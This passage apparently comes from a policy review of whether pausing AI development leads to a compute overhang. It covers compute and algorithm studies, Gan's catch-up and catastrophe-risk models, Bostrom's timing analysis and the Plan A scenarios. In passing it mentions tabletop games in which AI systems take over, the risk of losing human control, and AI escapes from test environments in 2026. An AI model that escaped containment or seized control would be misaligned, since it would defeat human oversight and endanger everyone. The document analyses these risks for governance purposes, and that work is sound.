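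Agents also make a research ban harder to sustain. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that restricting human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves, which would require only inference. The regime Barnett describes would still allow inference on existing models, on the assumption that they cannot yet do such research.

### Do better methods need more compute?

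Researchers test new methods by training models, mostly small ones, so a pause might slow progress in methods by limiting experiments. But a ban on large training runs would still allow the small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its products. The rest went into experiments and other training. Some of those experiments were probably large enough for a ban to cover, but if OpenAI had moved the final runs' share to smaller experiments, its compute for experiments and other training would have grown by about 11 per cent.

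A tighter limit on compute would affect experiments too, and two studies from 2025 reach very different conclusions about how much that would matter.

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. Nine had needed a negligible number of operations, although some of these had needed many chips at once. Limiting developers to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would still have permitted about half of the innovations, and so would limiting them to the hardware equivalent of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

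Half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress, because some ideas contribute far more than others. This may strengthen Barnett's conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gains they measured to the Transformer. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips that were much slower than H100s, which both limits would have allowed.

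The catalogue has other weaknesses, most of which lead it to understate the compute the innovations required. Papers rarely mention failed experiments, and later teams often used much more compute to check that an idea worked at scale. The catalogue also omits the many methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would probably use it more carefully.

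The compute behind each innovation has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, and Barnett thinks that limits around this level might slow progress. Such limits would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute that went into leading models in 2025.

The other study, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), starts from the overall trend instead of single inventions. It uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate.

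In the study's model, more compute allows larger training runs, which produce more capable models. It also allows more experiments, which produce better methods and make each training run more effective. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, both effects grow in step with compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents would succeed at one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching an 80 per cent success rate on such tasks would take seven years longer.

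Most of this result depends on the study's untested assumption that only compute, not the work of researchers, limits progress in methods. This assumption rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion from the start. The team did check another part of its model by comparing language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute, which supports the link between larger runs and capability but does not show whether better methods need more experiments. When the team let human researchers contribute as well, halving compute growth cut growth in the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50, but this version still gives AI researchers no role.

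For a ban on training runs alone, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The stock of chips would keep growing and researchers could use it for experiments, so even in Whitfill and colleagues' model, methods would improve at something like their usual rate. The conflict matters if governments stop chip production but allow research to continue. In the model, researchers with a fixed amount of compute make slower and slower progress because good ideas become harder to find. Barnett's catalogue suggests they could keep finding useful ideas for years with a tiny fraction of today's chips. However, the compute used to develop the ideas in the catalogue rose over time, which counts somewhat against this, since the ideas that needed little compute may have come first. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more.

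In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate directly whether AI companies can make up for scarce compute with more research labour, but their answer depended on which model they used. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, but in another, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. They also had to build their measures of compute and wages from limited data.

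AI companies could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing the results. A cheaper way is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The most useful experiment for understanding a pause would be to hold a team's compute fixed for a year and then test its new methods in a full-sized run, since smaller runs can't show whether a method works at scale. If the methods had improved about as much as other teams' methods, Barnett's view would look right.

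### Would a pause dry up investment?

The growth rates above come from years in which investors spent heavily on AI. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would slow the growth of nearly every input by reducing demand for it. Chip makers would invest less, laboratories would fund less research, and fewer people would enter the field. Many advances also depend on earlier ones, so developers might need nearly as long to work through them after a pause as they would have without one. The essay cites the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and argues that they would be more cautious if their largest customers stopped training.

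Commenters on the essay objected that growing use of existing models would sustain demand for chips, and that Nvidia sold graphics chips for video games long before AI companies wanted them. One commenter thought a pause would have to last at least five years, and look likely to continue, before it discouraged people from joining the field. Another estimated that a pause covering only the largest models would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem, and added that some companies might invest more because the pause would give them time to learn what the leading laboratories know and compete with them when it ended.

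Later evidence mostly supports what the commenters said about chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories, although OpenAI's share has been rising. Existing models could also be used much more than they are. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that there was a "massive product overhang", meaning that people had barely begun to learn what current models could do for them. Irving, who favours slowing down, thinks the benefits would keep growing even if new training stopped for ten years. Companies would need chips to deliver those benefits.

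The essay's argument is stronger when applied to the laboratories' funding. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money AI companies spend comes from outside investors, not customers. Many of these investors are presumably betting on future models, and a pause would make that bet less attractive. A short ban on training would probably change little, because companies have already ordered chips and started building data centres. The essay's argument would apply to a long ban, especially if investors came to expect it to last. A ban on research would go further, because companies would have no reason to keep many of their researchers. The laboratories might then lose people as the Pacific test organisation did after 1958.

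### How quickly spending could rebound

If investors did hold back during the pause and returned as soon as it ended, they could not make up for the lost spending at once, because large amounts of computing power take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting product.

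| What a company must do | Rough investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

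On these figures, a trillion-dollar chip cluster would arrive around 2035 rather than in 2030, the date a simple extrapolation gives. The estimates for data centres may be slightly too long. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its first large data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Building chip factories faster is harder, partly because the machines they need take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

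Lead times would do little to slow a jump after a ban on training alone. The chips would already be in data centres serving customers, and companies could switch many of them to training within weeks. Lead times would matter much more if the pause had stopped chip production. Factories would have to restart, and those that had lost skilled workers might take as long to recover as British gun makers did in the 1930s. Companies could shorten the wait if they knew when the pause would end and were free to build factories and data centres in advance.

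### Three years at current rates

Suppose a pause on large training runs lasts three years, while developers' chip capacity grows by a factor of 2.2 each year and their methods improve by a factor of 3. Over the three years, chip capacity grows about 10.6-fold and methods improve 27-fold. Multiplying the two gives about 290 times as much effective compute at the end of the pause as at the start.

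The figure of 2.2 is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for one company, OpenAI. It is based on the company's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later, so it leaves out improvements in chips. The growth rate of 3.3 for the world's total computing power includes them. The table shows the factor by which effective compute grows in three years at the old and newer rates, and how that changes if particular inputs stop growing.

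| | Chips 2.2, methods 3 | Chips 3.3, methods 3 | Chips 3.3, methods 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 290 | 970 | 36,000 |
| Chips stop getting better | 290 | 440 | 16,000 |
| Methods stop improving | 11 | 36 | 36 |
| Stock of chips stops growing | 27 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Chips and methods both stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows a ban on training runs that affects nothing else. The third row shows a fully effective research ban, and the last row shows the result if chip production stops too. Data and AI agents have no rows of their own because the estimates for methods already include their contribution.

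Some estimates are much larger. One commenter on the overhang essay calculated a 32,000-fold increase after three years, assuming that computing power per dollar quadruples each year, methods improve just as fast, and companies double their spending annually. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year. With that rate, a threefold yearly gain in methods, and the same growth in spending, the increase would be about 470-fold.

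Even a 970-fold gain in effective compute would not put developers ahead of where they would have been without the pause. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If better methods also make that compute 3 times as effective each year, three years without a pause would bring roughly 3,400 times as much effective compute. A 970-fold gain equals about two and a half years of that growth. Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips because companies have devoted a larger share of their chips to each run, which can't continue indefinitely. Once that share stops rising, three years without a pause would also bring a 970-fold gain, and developers who used everything they had stored up during a pause would catch up completely.

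The top row is therefore the maximum catch-up, given its growth rates, and several things would keep developers below it. Investors might buy fewer chips during the pause. Many of the new chips would be serving customers, and a company that moved them to training would lose revenue. Some methods that looked good in small experiments would fail in large runs, as some untested warheads failed in the 1960s. The figure of 27 for a frozen stock of chips is an especially large overestimate if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the past improvement in methods depended on growing compute.

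Capability also grows much more slowly than effective compute. In the model families that Whitfill and colleagues compared, ten times the training compute made the time horizon a little under three times as long. At that rate, 970 times the effective compute would let agents handle tasks about 23 times as long. That would still be a very large change if it came within a few months.

AI agents could raise the ceiling. The threefold rate of improvement in methods comes from years when people did nearly all the research. If agents raised that rate to tenfold during the pause, the same stock of chips would provide 36,000 times as much effective compute, rather than 970 times. A ban on large training runs would not prohibit most of the work behind that difference.

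## Models of catch-up after a pause

Effective compute measures the resources developers would have when a pause ended. It doesn't show how quickly they could turn those resources into capability, or whether faster progress would make a catastrophe more likely. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026). The model considers a single laboratory whose stock of chips keeps growing while its research is halted.

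### A laboratory with growing compute

Capability in the model is an index, F, that climbs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do all of software engineering by itself. At 1, it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The laboratory divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, and only capability research raises F. The speed of the climb at any moment is

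dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| t | Months since the climb began | |
| K | The laboratory's compute, equal to K₀e^(Gt), where K₀ is the starting amount | |
| G | Growth rate of compute | Compute doubles every 6 months |
| x | Share of compute used for capability research | One half |
| ε | How strongly research speed responds to research compute | One half |
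| φ(F) | How productive research is with AI of capability F | Rises tenfold during the climb |
| γ | Growth rate of research speed from extra compute alone, equal to εG | Speed doubles every 12 months |

With ε at one half, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) represents AI systems helping to build their successors, so at full speed the climb starts slowly and accelerates. It takes 18 months in all, and the upper half of the index takes the last three.

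### The catch-up equation

Suppose the laboratory stops capability research at month z and restarts δ months later. In the model, moving from one level of capability to another takes the same amount of research however long the laboratory waits. The research it does between two dates is proportional to the difference between the values of e^(γt) at those dates.

Let t₀ be the month in which the laboratory would have reached some later level without a pause, and tₚ the month in which it reaches that level with one. Without the pause, the research between month z and that level is proportional to e^(γt₀) − e^(γz). With the pause, the laboratory restarts at month z + δ, so the research is proportional to e^(γtₚ) − e^(γ(z+δ)). The two amounts must be equal, which gives

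e^(γtₚ) = e^(γt₀) + C, where C = e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1).

C represents the research that the laboratory would have done during the pause and now has to make up.

Gan's main example is a 12-month pause at the start of the climb. Research speed doubles every 12 months, so e^(γt) is 2^(t/12), and C is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. Without a pause, the climb ends in month 18, where 2^(18/12) is about 2.83. Adding C gives 3.83, which 2^(t/12) reaches at about month 23.2. The 12-month pause therefore delays the finish by 5.2 months. After the pause, the laboratory completes the climb in 11.2 months instead of 18 because it restarts with four times the compute, which doubles its starting speed.

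The same equation gives the delay at each level on the way.

| Capability | Month reached without a pause | Month reached with the pause | Delay in months | Speed compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2.0 times |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 1.4 times |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 18.0 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 1.35 times |

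The delay keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because C is positive and so tₚ is always later than t₀. This catch-up without overshoot comes entirely from the growth of compute. If compute stayed constant during the pause and afterwards, the laboratory would resume at its old speed and reach every later level exactly 12 months late.

In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, faster than the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured in the world's stock of chips. At Epoch AI's rate, the final delay would be 5.8 months instead of 5.2, and at the 2.2-fold annual growth estimated for OpenAI, it would be 7.2 months. The delay is therefore not very sensitive to the growth rate within this range.

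It is much more sensitive to the length of the pause.

| Pause at the start | Final delay in months | Length of the climb after restarting | Time spent in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 14.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 36 months | 21.6 | 3.6 months | 0.8 months |

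After a three-year pause, AI that surpasses every expert still arrives almost two years later than it otherwise would, but it comes less than a month after the halfway point. Critics of a pause fear this kind of compression.

The equation also applies to very short pauses. Stopping all capability research for six weeks at the start would delay the end by about 15 days. Lifland reported that the end would move by only two or three days after a six-week delay to pretraining, but in that case the laboratory's other research continues.

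### Risk per month and risk per step

Gan adds the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole climb gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's scenario, this probability is 75 per cent at full speed, so H is about 1.39.

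State hazard is the risk per month from using AI at a given level of capability. It accumulates as long as AI stays at that level. Step hazard is the risk per unit of capability gained, and comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan bases this split on a similar one by the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner.

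If each unit of capability gained adds a fixed amount of step hazard, the total doesn't depend on how fast a laboratory advances. A laboratory that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months. Total state hazard is higher when progress is slower, because the laboratory spends more months at each level.

Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 per cent, even if safety research achieves nothing. This is surprising because a pause keeps the existing AI in use for longer, which one would expect to raise the risk if nobody learns anything in the meantime.

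The first AI in the climb has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds 0.028 to H. After the pause, the laboratory passes through every level faster than it otherwise would have, which removes 0.201 from H. About 70 per cent of that saving comes from the upper half of the index. The laboratory's time there falls by less than a month, but state hazard at the top is about 0.6 a month, some 250 times that of the first AI. Overall, the pause lowers H by 0.173.

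This pause is beneficial only because of catch-up, which people usually raise as an objection to pausing. Without catch-up, the year of waiting would add exposure and raise the probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

A pause that starts later keeps a more dangerous AI in use. By month 12.8, capability has risen about a third of the way and state hazard is nearly ten times its starting level. A 12-month pause beginning then leaves the total risk unchanged. Starting any later increases the total risk, by 7.7 points if the pause begins at month 15.

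These figures depend on how steeply state hazard rises. If the hazard were the same at every level, a pause without learning would always increase the risk, because the whole climb would take longer. Gan also counts danger only until the climb ends, assuming that AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. That assumption favours getting through the last levels quickly.

The direction of Gan's result is more informative than its size, because the size depends on numbers that are judgments. Gan took the 18-month climb and the 75 per cent probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed the even split between state and step hazard. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and AI researchers in surveys gave medians of 5 to 10 per cent.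 If the full-speed probability were 25 per cent, the same pause would lower it by about 2.7 points. With a 36-month climb and the original 75 per cent, Gan puts the reduction at 2.3 points.

### When speed itself is dangerous

The benefit of the early pause disappears if step hazard rises sufficiently faster than speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the risk per month from new technology as proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ. Faster progress takes fewer months to reach the same level of technology, so the risk per unit of progress is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. Acceleration therefore reduces the total risk from new technology if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and increases it if ζ is above 1.

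Gan assumes that ζ is 1. If it is 2 instead, and the risks along the unpaused path are unchanged, the laboratory restarts at twice the old speed. The step hazard per unit of capability is then twice as high at first and still about 35 per cent higher at the top. This adds 0.287 to H, more than the 0.173 that the pause removed, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 78 per cent. On these numbers, the pause leaves that probability unchanged when ζ is about 1.65.

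For a longer pause, the exponent makes a large difference. After three years with no learning, the probability would be about 62 per cent if ζ were 1 and about 95 per cent if it were 2. The argument that overhang makes a pause dangerous therefore holds only if a burst of progress follows the pause and each step in that burst is more dangerous than the same step at a normal pace.

There are good reasons to think it might. A safety team with a fixed number of people can test one new model a month more thoroughly than two, and a company learns less from mistakes if the next model is already in training. Governments also need time to react. But nobody has measured ζ for AI, and it probably isn't constant. A team with spare capacity might handle a slightly faster pace but fail badly at twice that pace.

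Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why a fast pace may be less dangerous than this suggests. Some precautions protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, covers two risky biological experiments as well as it covers one, so it is worth paying for more monitoring when many are under way. In their model, a government that responds in this way can make acceleration safer even when ζ is above 1. They note that this doesn't apply to precautions each laboratory has to take separately, such as safety equipment. Much AI model testing seems closer to this second kind of precaution, since evaluators have to examine each model individually.

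### The case for moving quickly

*Existential Risk and Growth* argues more broadly that people worried about human survival should often welcome faster progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with the case where risk depends only on the level of technology. To get the total risk, they multiply the risk per year at each level by the time spent there, then add up the results. Faster progress shortens that time and so lowers the total, as long as the world will eventually become safe. If it won't, a catastrophe is certain however fast progress is.

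They illustrate this by imagining a return to the world of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Remaining at that stage would also eventually be fatal, because any constant risk adds up to near-certainty over enough time.

They then explain why the world might become safer. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to give up more of their income for safety. Risk first rises as dangerous technologies arrive, then falls as societies pay to control them. In an illustrative example, a sudden leap ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from 65 per cent to about 65.7 per cent. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically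 positive and could easily be high.

Web Smith, in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), overstates Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work by presenting it as an argument against technological pauses in general. Smith also quotes a passage saying that "faster growth increases transition risk" when hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also analyse a balanced acceleration of all technology, whereas an AI pause would stop one technology and let work on vaccines, computer security and most other things continue.

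One of their examples fits an AI pause better. In it, safety measures improve over time, regardless of how fast the dangerous technology advances. Speeding up that technology can then reduce the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. A pause would be most valuable in such a world, because inspection systems, laws and tests would improve while AI capabilities did not. It would be much less valuable if progress in safety depended on having more capable AI to study.

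Gan's early pause also falls outside their basic argument. In their simplest model, slowing progress doesn't change the speed at each later level, so the extra time only adds exposure to risk. In Gan's model, a pause at a fairly safe level shortens the time spent at dangerous ones. The two results are consistent because both follow from how much time people spend at each level.

### Restarting on the old schedule

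The laboratory doesn't have to use its extra chips to go faster. Suppose it has 100 units of compute when it stops and uses 50 of them for capability research. A year later it has 400 units. If it again uses 50, an eighth of the total instead of a half, it restarts at the old speed. As its compute keeps growing, it can follow the whole of the original path exactly a year late with one eighth of its compute. Gan calls this the replay identity. For a delay of τ months it is

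x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

where x₀ is the original research share and u is the number of months since the climb began or resumed. The smaller share of a larger stock equals the original amount of research compute at every stage.

A government could use this identity to turn catch-up into permanent delay. It would limit the compute that developers may use for capability research after the pause, and raise that limit at the pace compute would have grown without a pause. Chips beyond the limit could serve customers or support safety research. This would prevent the compressed climbs in the earlier table and any extra danger from a ζ above 1.

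When safety research is assumed to reduce hazard, it has a much larger effect than catch-up. Gan sets its productivity so that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Gan derived that figure from another AI Futures Project judgment, that mandatory risk assessments would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. If the laboratory moves its research compute into safety during a 12-month pause at the start and then follows its original path, the probability falls to 15 per cent. If a similar pause starts at month 1.5 and the laboratory then restarts with its full research share, the probability falls to 20 per cent.

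The safest plan Gan describes puts all compute into safety research for a year, then one eighth into capability and seven eighths into safety. The probability of catastrophe drops to 2 per cent, or to 8 per cent if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as assumed. But customers get no compute for 30 months, which a company could hardly survive without public money. A milder plan with 7.5 months of learning gives customers 39 per cent of compute during the climb and leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe at the assumed productivity.

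Gan looked for rules that could guarantee both a delay of no more than 12 months and a ceiling on monthly risk, which the scenario sets at about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. No rule can guarantee both if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, because the laboratory couldn't learn enough in the time available. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a government that promised both today would not know whether it could keep its promises.

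Replay would also be hard to sustain. The climb would end in month 30, nearly seven months later than if the laboratory used its full research share, and every competitor would have a reason to use its spare chips. The government would have to check how laboratories were using their chips, and Gan acknowledges that capability research is difficult to tell apart from safety research.

### Pause early or late?

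In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom often recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if the launch of superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then increase the average number of years people have left, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

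Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. The table gives the best delay in the basic timing model from the online version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The rows show the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
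| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The best delay usually grows if people value later years less than earlier ones, but it tends to shrink again if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now.

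This timing model leaves out the interests of future generations. Bostrom had planned a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk but set it aside. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future would accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in risk, unless waiting brought other dangers.

The basic model also has no overhang. In it, the risk of the launch only falls over time, so a long wait never makes the restart more dangerous. Bostrom does warn that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good" and, according to Gan, lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. In Bostrom's terms, a pause that safety researchers fail to use would be harmful even without an overhang, because people would die during the wait.

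Bostrom's late pause and Gan's early one rest on different views about what safety researchers need. In Gan's main scenario, knowledge gained from weak models protects equally well against strong ones, so learning early is best. A month of pause at the usual level of safety research stops being worthwhile at month 15.9, when the AI in use has become too dangerous and little risk is left to prevent. In another of Gan's scenarios, safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, which moves the best time for a 12-month pause to month 9.2. Waiting until then brings a modest gain, lowering the probability of catastrophe to 27 per cent instead of 30.

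The case for a late pause also depends on how dangerous a very capable system is while its developers study it. In Gan's model, such a system carries a high state hazard every month, so pausing near the top of the capability range adds a lot of risk. Bostrom proposes pausing before full deployment, when the system would presumably be better contained. A late pause would give developers the most relevant system to study if they could keep it secure, but the escapes from test environments in 2026 make it risky to assume they could.

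### What the models leave out

Gan's model rules out a sudden jump because it assumes that a laboratory with extra chips does research faster but still has to pass through every level in turn. Belrose feared that a laboratory would use all its accumulated chips for a single very large training run. If capability depends mostly on the size of that run, the catch-up equation understates how abruptly capability would rise after a pause.

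The model also omits methods that researchers discover during the pause and save for later. In the 12-month example, the laboratory restarts at twice its former speed because it has more chips. As a rough estimate from the equation, stored methods would have to make its research another 2.2 times as fast for the climb to end in month 18, as it would have without a pause. Even better methods would produce overshoot. These methods would have to go beyond those the laboratory would have found during a normal climb, and a ban on capability research, which is the kind of pause Gan models, would leave little opportunity to find them.

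The model also fixes the growth of compute in advance, so investors don't buy fewer chips because of a pause, and a company that expects one doesn't buy more beforehand. A long pause that discouraged investment would lead to less catch-up than the equation gives.

The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys every rule, and it represents rivals only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a competing country that starts six months behind and can cheat. If the leader stops, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

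When both countries pause, the follower's compute still grows, so the follower could close the same gap faster if it secretly broke the agreement. After 24 months of pause it would need 5.74 months instead of 12, leaving the leader less than half as long to discover the violation and respond. To deter cheating, the countries would need more intensive and more expensive monitoring as the pause continued. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them, though neither country has become more capable in the meantime.

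## Scenario analyses: pausing software, hardware or both

Gan's models mostly leave out politics. A written scenario includes it by following governments and companies year by year through one imagined future. The writer has to decide who inspects which data centres, what each government wants and what it does next, which makes gaps easier to see than they would be in a list of principles. But a scenario can't show how likely its events are, because it follows a single path the writer chose.

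The most detailed scenario of an AI slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents its plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about governments' choices. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, objected that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. The main story also offers little evidence about overhang, because its agreement lasts until 2040 and so it never tests the effect of the accumulated chips.

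The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo described the results in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. About ten games began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the others. But roughly two of these ended as critics of a pause fear. Governments limited how much compute developers could use for AI, without checking what they used it for, and safety research made little progress. A few years later a new American administration lifted the limits, developers raced to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), and the AI systems took over. The players decided what happened, so the games illustrate the overhang argument but are not independent evidence for it.

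### A deal that lets chips grow

In the default scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The two countries trace almost all existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and together raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AI matches the best human experts, and use very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

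The deal forbids a software-driven intelligence explosion and slows the improvement of methods. Companies may still look for new methods but must publish any they find, and an international body, the Consortium, decides which are too dangerous to use. The AI Futures Project expects companies to invest less in this research if they can't keep discoveries from rivals, and it sees that as an advantage. Readers of the plan replied that researchers like to publish and that the first company to use a method still gains something. One of these readers reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has since accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. Another reader doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than half.

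Meanwhile, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. The early rate is well above the 3.3-fold annual growth Epoch AI has measured in recent years.

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for preferring gains from hardware. If the deal fails, governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent algorithms. He also suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, and only a little from making familiar models larger. Extra chips would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs. For example, today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words, but future models might reason more efficiently in strings of numbers that people can't read, which researchers call neuralese. If readable reasoning needed ten times the compute, a company whose compute was growing quickly could make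 up the difference within a year or two, while a company with a fixed stock of chips would have to run its AI at a tenth of the scale.

Hardware also spreads less easily than software, because a government running a secret AI project could copy published methods but would have to hide its chips. In the scenario's example, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks such a small project could soon reach superintelligence should be even more worried about the present race, in which companies with far more chips could do so much sooner.

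### How fast would a collapse be?

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares these chips to dry wood piled up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. If the deal collapsed, developers could use them all for the intelligence explosion that the deal had prevented.

If compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year, it increases about 100-fold in the three years to the start of 2033. It then increases roughly another 100-fold by 2040, with one more year at that rate and six at 0.2 powers of ten a year, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the pause collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which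 Forethought rounds to about 600.

The result depends heavily on the fivefold figure, which is a judgment about an event nobody has observed. The table shows how long an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take after a collapse. In Gan's model, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
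|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3.2 times (Gan's model) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

The result also depends on how fast compute is assumed to grow. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year until 2033, it would be only 36 times as large, and the explosion would take a month under the fivefold rule.

A LessWrong commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thought the largest speed-ups were impossible because some steps take a fixed time. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more chips won't bring it sooner. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take about 50 days after a collapse in 2033 and 37 days after one in 2040, so 14 hours looks like a lower limit. Still, 37 days would be dangerously short if safety researchers needed most of the original year.

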